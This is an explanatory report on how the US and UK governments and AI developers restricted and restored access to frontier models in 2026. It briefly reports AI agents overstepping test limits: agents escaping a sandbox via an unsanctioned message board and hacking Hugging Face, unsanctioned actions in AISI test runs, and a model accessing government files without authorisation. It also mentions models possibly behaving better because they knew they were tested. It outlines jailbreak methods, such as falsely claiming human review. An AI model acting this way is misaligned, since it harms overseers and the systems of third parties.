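# Information-sharing restrictions between governments and AI developers after security breaches

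## What is shared, who receives it and what counts as a breach

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, tell governments a good deal about them. Government testers in the United States and the United Kingdom try new models, often before customers can, and report the faults they find to the developer. Some of the material they exchange would also help a thief, a rival company or a hostile state, so after a security breach, governments and developers have to decide who may keep receiving it and on what terms.

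This became an issue between allies in 2026 because the US government narrowed foreign access to several new American models. Officials did not always cite a breach, so it helps to distinguish the reasons they state from those that journalists report from unnamed sources and those that observers infer.

### Five kinds of material

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Whoever holds a copy can run the model without its developer. According to the US research organisation RAND (2024), a thief would still need computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the architecture, meaning the layout of the network, which the thief might infer from the weights. Training cost an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures date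 from 2024, but the gap between the cost of running a model and the cost of training one explains much of the care that developers take. It helps defenders that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, which makes copying easier to notice, and that most people who use a model never need to read its weights.

With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's computers. The user sends prompts and gets answers back, and the developer can watch the traffic and close the account. How much the user can do depends on safeguards such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Government testers often work without these protections, because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the US testing centre, CAISI, models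 with reduced or removed safeguards. An intruder who took over such a tester's account could misuse the model much as a thief of the weights could, until the developer noticed. A rival can also exploit ordinary access through distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this to its models.

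Evaluation results show what a model can do, where it fails and how well its safeguards hold. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, pointed out that leaked results can steer a competitor or a malicious group towards lines of research that they would not have thought promising. Leaking the methods behind the results is a further risk, because others could use a tested procedure for drawing out a dangerous ability as a set of instructions. Before a model's release, Thurnherr would by default withhold test results from allied institutes, but might share them with a particular trusted ally. After release, Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share those same results. The scheme is tentative and based on reasoning about risks, not on a record of past leaks.

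Technical details cover architecture, training methods and the design of safeguards. One indication of their value is that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to a second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). This knowledge is held in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. An engineer can remember an architecture and take it out of the building that way, but can't remember terabytes of weights.

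The last kind of shared information is findings, such as a jailbreak (a method of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent) that a tester discovers, or a flaw in widely used software that a model discovers. Findings are short, easy to pass on and immediately usable, whether to fix the fault or to exploit it. Reports on break-ins at AI companies are also findings. Thurnherr counted them among the most sensitive items because a detailed report would show the next thief where to try.

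| Material | What a recipient can do with it | What its loss would cost | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run, copy and alter the model without the developer | The investment in training, and any control over misuse | No |
| Hosted access with safeguards | Use the model within limits; collect answers for distillation | Usually modest while the developer is watching | Yes, by closing the account |
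| Hosted access without safeguards | Measure dangerous abilities directly | Serious misuse until the developer notices | Yes, except for answers already given |
| Evaluation results | Judge risks and prepare defences | Hints for rivals; companies' trust in the tester | No, though results lose some sensitivity after release |
| Technical details | Aim tests at likely weak points; build similar models | Part of the developer's lead | No |
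| Jailbreaks and software flaws | Repair the fault or exploit it | Attacks until somebody fixes the fault | No, but a repair makes the finding nearly worthless |

### The parties

The developers that matter most here are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, all of them American companies or parts of American companies. Their main contact in the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. CAISI kept testing models after observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up the industry, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of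 them on unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

In June 2026, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave formal roles to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive systems, and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which advises the president on cybersecurity from within the White House. The NSA's director decides which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models", in consultation with the National Cyber Director and others. Developers may then voluntarily give the federal government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order does not specify whether allied governments count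 as trusted partners. In September 2026, according to unnamed sources cited by Politico, ONCD asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that a senior official explained the request without mentioning a breach, saying that the companies are American and that the US treats every new frontier model this way.

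The British testers work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), now part of the Cabinet Office. AISI says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. No British law requires companies to submit models to it. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended this voluntary system without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

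Information given to AISI could also reach other allied governments, some of which have their own institutes. The UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks* records that the British and Australian institutes agreed in May 2026 to exchange research findings and information on frontier capabilities. Information that an American company gives the British government could therefore in principle reach the Australian government, unless some condition prevents it. Private evaluators can also receive information. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists one of them, METR, alongside AISI and CAISI as an outside tester of its models. A few such organisations now have embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff.

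### What the testing agreements contain

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements in August 2024, each in a memorandum of understanding with the body that is now CAISI. The agreements were to give the government access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart on recommendations to the two companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and a spokesperson told Axios that the two older partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda.

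Little is known about how these agreements protect confidential material. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reports that NIST refused to release the 2024 texts, citing "commercial sensitivities". NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements mentions information-sharing and tests in classified environments, but does not say whether CAISI may pass a result to a foreign institute. The June order lists the subjects that terms of access should cover, including confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, but leaves the terms themselves to the officials who design the framework.

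Britain has published at least one agreement in full. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), signed by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), runs for 36 months and offers AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. It is voluntary and not legally binding. Its only passage on data handling covers privacy law and personal data, and it has no clause on keeping model information secret or passing it to third parties. Separate, unpublished terms may well exist. The government also will not disclose which models AISI has received. When asked about OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta in January 2026, a minister cited commercial and security sensitivities in a written answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a given restriction enforces an existing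 promise or adds a new one.

More is public about what testers receive in practice. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists model versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, early versions of its classifiers, documents on how the safeguards fit together, known vulnerabilities, and live classifier scores. The scores let a tester see how close an attack came to succeeding. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both Anthropic and OpenAI supplied non-public tools and safeguard details. Neither account mentions model weights. Testers also send back jailbreaks, which are at least as sensitive as anything they were given. A leak at a government institute could therefore expose both a company's defences and proven ways around them.

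### Five kinds of breach

"Security breach" covers five different events in what follows, and a restriction that answers one of them may do nothing about another.

Theft means that an outsider copies weights, code or documents. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irretrievably by 2024. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported, according to the Greek news site Protothema, that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on RAND's five-level scale. A company at level three can withstand conventional attacks but not espionage by the most capable states. RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. Ending a foreign tester's hosted access would not reduce the risk of theft, because the tester never held the weights.

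An insider who leaks information has permission to know it and may not intend any harm. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated threats through people as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level, and their report singles out casual conversations and conference talks. Its central remedy is compartmentalisation, under which each employee sees only part of the information. Cutting off a foreign tester removes any insiders the tester might have had, but not those at the developer.

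Unauthorised access is the use of a model or file without permission, for example through a borrowed password. If the intruder reached only a hosted model, the developer can shut the account and has lost no weights. Having fewer outside users directly helps prevent this kind of access, because every account is a possible way in.

A user can bypass safeguards without breaking into any system, as when a paying customer finds a jailbreak. CAISI and AISI testers got past an early Anthropic classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. Another of their jailbreaks worked so generally that Anthropic rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards instead of patching the single fault. The sensible restriction after a bypass is to share the method with only a small group until a repair is ready, and that group has to include the people who can test the repair.

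An intrusion by an AI agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, differs from all of these because the model itself is the intruder. A letter published by the UK Parliament describes how, in July 2026, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board and then hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Government testers at AISI also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 test runs that month by agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though they identified no real-world harm. eWeek links the risk to internet access, tools, credentials and reduced safeguards, all of which are features of the test set-up. A developer worried about this could reasonably require a tester to isolate its systems, but withholding evaluation results from that tester would not reduce the risk.

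### Tools that restrict sharing

Governments and AI developers usually use contracts to restrict the use of shared information. A nondisclosure agreement binds whoever signs it and lets the injured party sue after a leak, but a lawsuit can't make the information secret again. Where a memorandum is not legally binding, as with Google DeepMind's in Britain, the company's main protection is that it can stop providing access.

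Originator control bars a recipient from passing on information without the supplier's consent. The practice comes from intelligence work, where US agencies mark documents covered by it "ORCON". If CAISI gave AISI a test result on these terms, AISI could use it but would have to ask CAISI before sending it to Australia. The rule suits evaluation results and findings, which a supplier cannot take back once shared. But it relies on the recipient's good faith, because the supplier may never learn of a breach.

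Classification is stricter. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see classified information, and they must handle it on approved systems. In general, the US government can classify only information it owns, produces or controls, so it cannot classify a company's own test results just because they are alarming. It can, however, classify the results of its own tests. The June order calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities, and for officials to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Developers might therefore not learn everything the government knows about their models, and a foreign institute would need clearance and a US decision to release the information to its country.

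Export controls are legally binding and have the widest reach. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which require a licence before some goods, software and technology leave the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, as BIS's *Deemed exports* defines it, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export. For example, showing controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco is legally an export to India. BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* explains that the employer needs a licence only if sending the code to India would require one. Permanent residents and naturalised citizens are exempt. A related rule on "deemed re-exports" applies abroad, so a British recipient could need American permission before showing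 the technology to a worker from a third country.

BIS usually controls items through published lists, and no entry for model weights is in force. A Biden-era rule would have created one, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. BIS can act faster by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once and, according to the legal publication Lawfare, without the usual public consultation. The Commerce Department used such a letter in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

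It is unsettled whether the regulations cover access to hosted models. Giving somebody the weights probably releases technology, since the weights are the technology, but a user of a hosted model sees only its answers. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and it explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The government's best reply is that if a user can rebuild much of a model from its answers, a process called distillation, then access amounts to a slow transfer. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this reply is weak, by analogy with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The analogy is a good one, but a lawsuit filed on 23 June 2026 put the question before a court.

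As far as the reporting shows, ONCD's request in September 2026 relied on none of these powers. Companies give AISI access voluntarily, so a company that wants to comply with the request can choose not to send the model.

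## How access to new American models was cut and restored in 2026

As far as is publicly known, the US government used a legally binding order to cut foreign access to new AI models only once in 2026, against Anthropic in June. Two other restrictions, one on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and one on testing in Britain, came from government requests. Anthropic also launched a model in September for American organisations only, without telling AISI why.

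| Restriction | Known trigger | Form | Who lost access | Reason given | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | A reported jailbreak of Fable 5 | Commerce Department order | Foreign nationals by law, every user in practice | National security, without details | Partial return on 26 June; Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | The model's abilities | Government request | Everyone except about 20 customers | Testing before a wider release | General release on 9 July |
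| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | None known | Anthropic's launch terms | Organisations outside the US, including AISI | None given to AISI | Unclear for this model |
| New OpenAI and Anthropic models, reported 24 September | None known | ONCD request | AISI, until US testers had finished | The companies are American, and US systems should be secure first | Reversal reported on 11 October |

### The directive of 12 June

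On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that block most cybersecurity requests and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected companies and agencies look for flaws in their own software. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that about 200 firms had access to Mythos in early June. British testers had seen both models before the launch. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had them, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026).

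At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, three days after launching them.

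Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter cited national security authorities and gave no specifics. The more detailed explanation, that officials had learned of a jailbreak of Fable 5, comes from Anthropic and journalists.

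Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, had found the method. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said the technique consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes a much more serious concern, that bypassing the guardrails would give access to the model's unrestricted cyber abilities, including finding previously unknown vulnerabilities and writing working attack code.

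Whether the order was proportionate depends on which of these descriptions is right. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic did not deny that somebody had got past a safeguard, but argued that this gave access to nothing dangerous. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets a borderline request through is still far from getting help with harmful tasks. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers had got only into this safety margin. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a whole class of harmful abilities.

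The company had a large financial stake in this argument, having filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier. But it had some outside support. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk that other publicly available models did not also pose. On the public evidence, the jailbreak looks real but minor. However, the government has not published its technical case, so officials may have had evidence that Anthropic and Stamos never saw.

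The two sides also had no shared scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's method would score very low on the first measure. It might score higher on the third, because writing a request to read and repair code takes little skill.

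The ban was also an odd remedy for a jailbreak, since a jailbreak works for anyone who types it in. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the technique while a British bank's security team lost access to the model. Officials may have worried mainly about foreign attackers. They may also have chosen export controls because an "is informed" letter was the fastest binding tool they had. The government has not confirmed either explanation.

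### The return of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic and the administration then talked daily for two weeks. Co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Chief executive Dario Amodei, who had a more contentious relationship with the administration, took a hands-off role. US officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to people familiar with the talks who spoke to Bloomberg.

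On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. In *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, Fatimah (2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions, all American, would get access. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick's letter did not mention any change for Fable 5.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That order would make sense if officials cared more about who was using the model than about what it would agree to do. They could review a list of a hundred or so infrastructure operators, but they could not review every user of Fable 5, which Anthropic described as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Fable 5 therefore had to rely on its safeguards instead of a list of approved users.

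Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why its parent, the Commerce Department, needed to cut off everyone's access to the model. However, this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and Anthropic was not a neutral party.

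The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. DW reports that, in a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick tied the decision to promises from Anthropic, including one to proactively detect and address security risks. In public he put it differently, writing on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

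Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. For models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, it promised to give designated government partners earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work alongside the evaluators. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for testing, provide its misuse reports before publishing them, and supply computing power for government research. These commitments are to the US government, and the list includes no equivalent commitment to allies.

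Lifting the controls did not restore access for every foreign user. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for the rest of Glasswing, including its international members. The European Union had been offered access to Mythos in early June and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). AISI, however, had access to Mythos 5 in July, when it ran the tests in which agents took unsanctioned actions.

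### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models, named Sol, Terra and Luna, on the same day that access to Mythos 5 was partly restored. It had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, OpenAI began with a preview for a small group of partners instead of a general release.

No jailbreak, theft or leak is known to have prompted this. Quartz (2026) lists Sol's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity among the reasons for federal scrutiny. OpenAI thought that Sol was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, and that it stayed below the company's risk threshold, but acknowledged some uncertainty about what the model could do in combination with other tools.

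Accounts differ on how much control the government had over who could use Sol. OpenAI said that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it notified the government. O'Brien reports that only customers approved by the administration, roughly 20 of them, could use Sol, and Quartz also describes a list curated by the government. OpenAI had not named any of them when O'Brien wrote, so it is hard to know whether they included foreign organisations. Most Americans were also denied access, so this was a general restriction on release rather than one aimed at foreigners.

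The restriction on OpenAI's model ended faster than the Anthropic dispute. CAISI evaluated the model, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and the model went on general release on 9 July with the administration's approval. OpenAI had gone along with the request because it saw this as the best route to a broad release, but it said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

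The Trump administration's feud with Anthropic doesn't explain the restrictions as a whole, because within two weeks of the June directive the government was also holding back an OpenAI model, and it had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI. Anthropic had wanted limits on military use of its models, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, and the two sides were already in court. Chatham House treats the export controls as part of that dispute. Bad relations may help explain why Anthropic got an order while OpenAI got a request, but the Amazon report gives the June directive a more direct cause.

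The policy was also unclear to Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who could have access to a new model, without a law or process for doing so. In August, members of the US Senate (2026) asked the administration to explain within 30 days how it was currently limiting model access, in an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary.

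### Mythos 5.1 and the AISI director's letter

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and said it was available only to a set of US organisations. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model for pre-release testing. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded AISI from its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

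Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it regulated online speech less. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, which reports Byrne's remark, also raises the possibility that this was only a single decision about a single model.

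OpenAI's behaviour at the time partly supports that last reading. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which the Cabinet Office called OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release and within about a week of the Mythos 5.1 launch. American companies had therefore not all stopped working with British testers, whatever Anthropic's reason was.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, made the same point when he wrote in September to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne had already complained, in a letter of 7 September published by UK Parliament, that his committee had asked for a meeting in July and had heard nothing definite until that week, when AISI proposed a date in the parliamentary recess.

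De Zoete acknowledged that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. According to Kelly, he added that Anthropic had made clear at launch that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He also said that AISI spoke daily with Anthropic and other companies, and cited GPT-6 Astra as evidence that it still tested the models that mattered. The Indian newspaper Mint quotes his claim that AISI's relationships let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". As a director defending his institute before a critical committee, he had reason to stress what it still had. But his statement about other foreign organisations is specific and agrees with Anthropic's own announcement, so it deserves more weight than his reassurances.

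In September Anthropic said that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to more domestic and international partners, and on 30 June it had said nearly the same about Mythos 5. It seems likely that the government kept some say over foreign access to the Mythos models after the export controls ended, and that Mythos 5.1 started under the same arrangement. No official has confirmed this.

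### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US authorities test new models before AISI did. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

Besides the companies' nationality, the senior administration official who spoke to Politico cited the government's wish to make sure that US systems were secure before American partners received the models. The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

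That last claim seems to conflict with what happened in the summer if it means that AISI had to wait until after a model's release. AISI had access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their June launch, and to GPT-6 Astra before its release. The claim could still be true if the policy only set the order of testing, because CAISI might have finished with a model early enough for AISI to start before its release. AISI would then lose some days or weeks with each model, and would lose pre-release access entirely only if the company launched soon after the American tests. It is not publicly known whether CAISI tested GPT-6 Astra first.

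It is equally uncertain whether the request caused Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1. Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Later accounts are firmer. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that the request led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing the model, and Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, agrees. But Butcher also dates the White House's instruction to September, too late to have plausibly stopped tests that would have taken place before the launch on 1 September. Either the request was made earlier, as the official's mention of an existing policy suggests, or Anthropic at first had some other reason for holding the model back.

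It is also unclear whether Anthropic withheld Claude Opus 5.5 from AISI, or whether OpenAI withheld GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies launched these models on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. Kelly connects the request to them, but neither company had confirmed to Kelly's outlet that it withheld its models from AISI.

The timing suggests that officials may have been thinking of an incident Australia's prime minister disclosed the same week, in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Mint infers that the White House may have worried that foreign governments would have powerful models before American authorities had assessed them. That is consistent with the official's remark about securing US systems, but the official did not mention Australia or any other incident.

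### Whether a breach at AISI played a part

There is no known public evidence that AISI leaked anything from an American company or lost access because of a leak. Bloomberg's report of the request, as carried by Mint and Business Standard, does not mention one. The administration official's explanation was about where the companies are based, and would apply equally to a foreign institute with perfect security.

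Governments sometimes keep a leak quiet, so the lack of an accusation against AISI proves little by itself. The pattern of access is better evidence. If Washington or Anthropic had lost confidence in AISI, they would have had a reason to exclude it, but not every other organisation outside the United States. OpenAI would also have had reason to worry, yet it let AISI test GPT-6 Astra at about the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. When access returned in October, reports credited a minister's lobbying, and none described an investigation at AISI or a fix to its security.

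No source links the loss of access to AISI's one known security incident, which happened in July during its tests of Mythos 5. The timing could suggest a connection, since AISI published its account on 4 August, four weeks before the launch of Mythos 5.1, but the incident was an intrusion by an AI agent, not a leak. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on 23 October alongside a report by AISI itself, which suggests that Anthropic still trusted AISI as a tester.

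Of the four restrictions, only the June directive was reported to be a response to a security breach, in which researchers at a friendly company bypassed safeguards. The reported reason for restricting GPT-5.6 was the model's capabilities. The stated reason for the September request was based on nationality and defence, while Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 can only be inferred.

### The October reversal and what AISI has received since

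The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its objection. According to Butcher's summary, AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied behind the scenes. But the September reports of the request had named only Anthropic and OpenAI.

Narayan confirmed the outcome the next day in a London speech, saying that Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Spokespersons for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that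 AI developers not share models*, so the on-the-record confirmation comes from the British government, which had the most to gain from announcing it.

Even at face value, the reversal only meant that American developers could share models early without defying the administration. They could still choose not to, and AISI had no right to any model. Narayan seemed aware that this arrangement was fragile. When Bloomberg asked whether it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

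There is some evidence that AISI has tested models newer than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares the October reports from Anthropic and AISI and says they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. This suggests that AISI had access to at least some later models by 23 October, but it does not show that AISI had them before release or that Mythos 5.1 was among them.

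It is also unclear whether AISI received Mythos 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before they launched. Both came after the October understanding, so they would be good tests of it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a report on Mythos 5.2's capabilities by the private evaluator METR, so at least one outside organisation assessed that model. The British government does not disclose which models AISI receives, so it is unlikely to resolve the question soon.

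## The case for review by the home government first

The White House wanted American systems to be secure before British testers received new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials have not explained their reasoning in detail, but much of it can be inferred from the June executive order and from an exercise in which a Mythos model searched the US government's systems for flaws.

### The patching window

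Models that are good at cybersecurity can find flaws that nobody has noticed in years of using a program. Repairing a flaw usually takes longer than finding it, because somebody has to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else and install it on every affected machine. During this interval, called the patching window, anyone else with the same model could find the flaw and exploit it.

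The US government has limited ability to speed up repairs, but it can influence who has the model before they are finished. Suppose repairs take 30 days. If a foreign tester gets the model at the same time as US agencies, then for 30 days somebody outside the government has a tool for finding weak points in American systems that are still vulnerable. If the tester waits until the repairs are finished, it never has the model while those systems are unrepaired.

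The window is long compared with the time an attack takes. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reported in July that organisations may have only hours to install a fix once a flaw becomes public. Even the NSA takes longer. In November, one of its internal communications systems went down while the agency was patching a flaw announced the month before, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). Researchers had relied heavily on AI to find that flaw.

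The most plausible way for British testers' early access to cause harm is that a hostile state takes over a tester's account and gets a model without safeguards. An agent could also break out of its test, or a foreign official could pass a newly found flaw to an agency that handles it carelessly. Each of these may be unlikely in a given month, but a way into classified American networks would be extremely valuable to a spy service, and making allies wait a month would do the United States little harm. Allies also have an interest in keeping those networks secure, because they hold intelligence that the allies have supplied.

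### What Mythos found in government systems

The two public accounts of the exercise differ on how far the model got. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told a Senate hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command.

An unnamed US official gave a narrower account on 23 June in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together under Project Glasswing, and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. This did not mean the model could exploit them in that time, the official added.

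If Warner was right, an attacker with Mythos could have broken into most classified networks within a day. By the official's account, the attacker would have known about some weak points but might still have needed much longer to get through them, leaving time for repairs. Warner was repeating what somebody had told him, while the official had a reason to play down an embarrassing result. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

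According to both accounts, Mythos found real weaknesses within hours, which is enough for the patching-window argument. But neither account includes how long the repairs took, so it is unclear whether a 30-day head start is too short or too long.

The exercise also shows how useful such a model is to defenders. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA lost access to Mythos during the government's dispute with Anthropic. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the administration to lift its June directive, partly because it took good tools away from defenders. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". If so, keeping one model from foreign testers gives only partial protection, since an attacker could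 use another.

### The June order and the July framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, combines repairs to cyber defences with up to 30 days of early access for the government. It gave officials 30 days to start strengthening the defences of military, national security and civilian government systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a different body from CAISI, is responsible for directing the civilian repairs. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of early access, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

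The 30 days in the order run up to a model's release to trusted partners, so the public launch can come later, although news reports often describe the period as a review before public release. The White House's published text also states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

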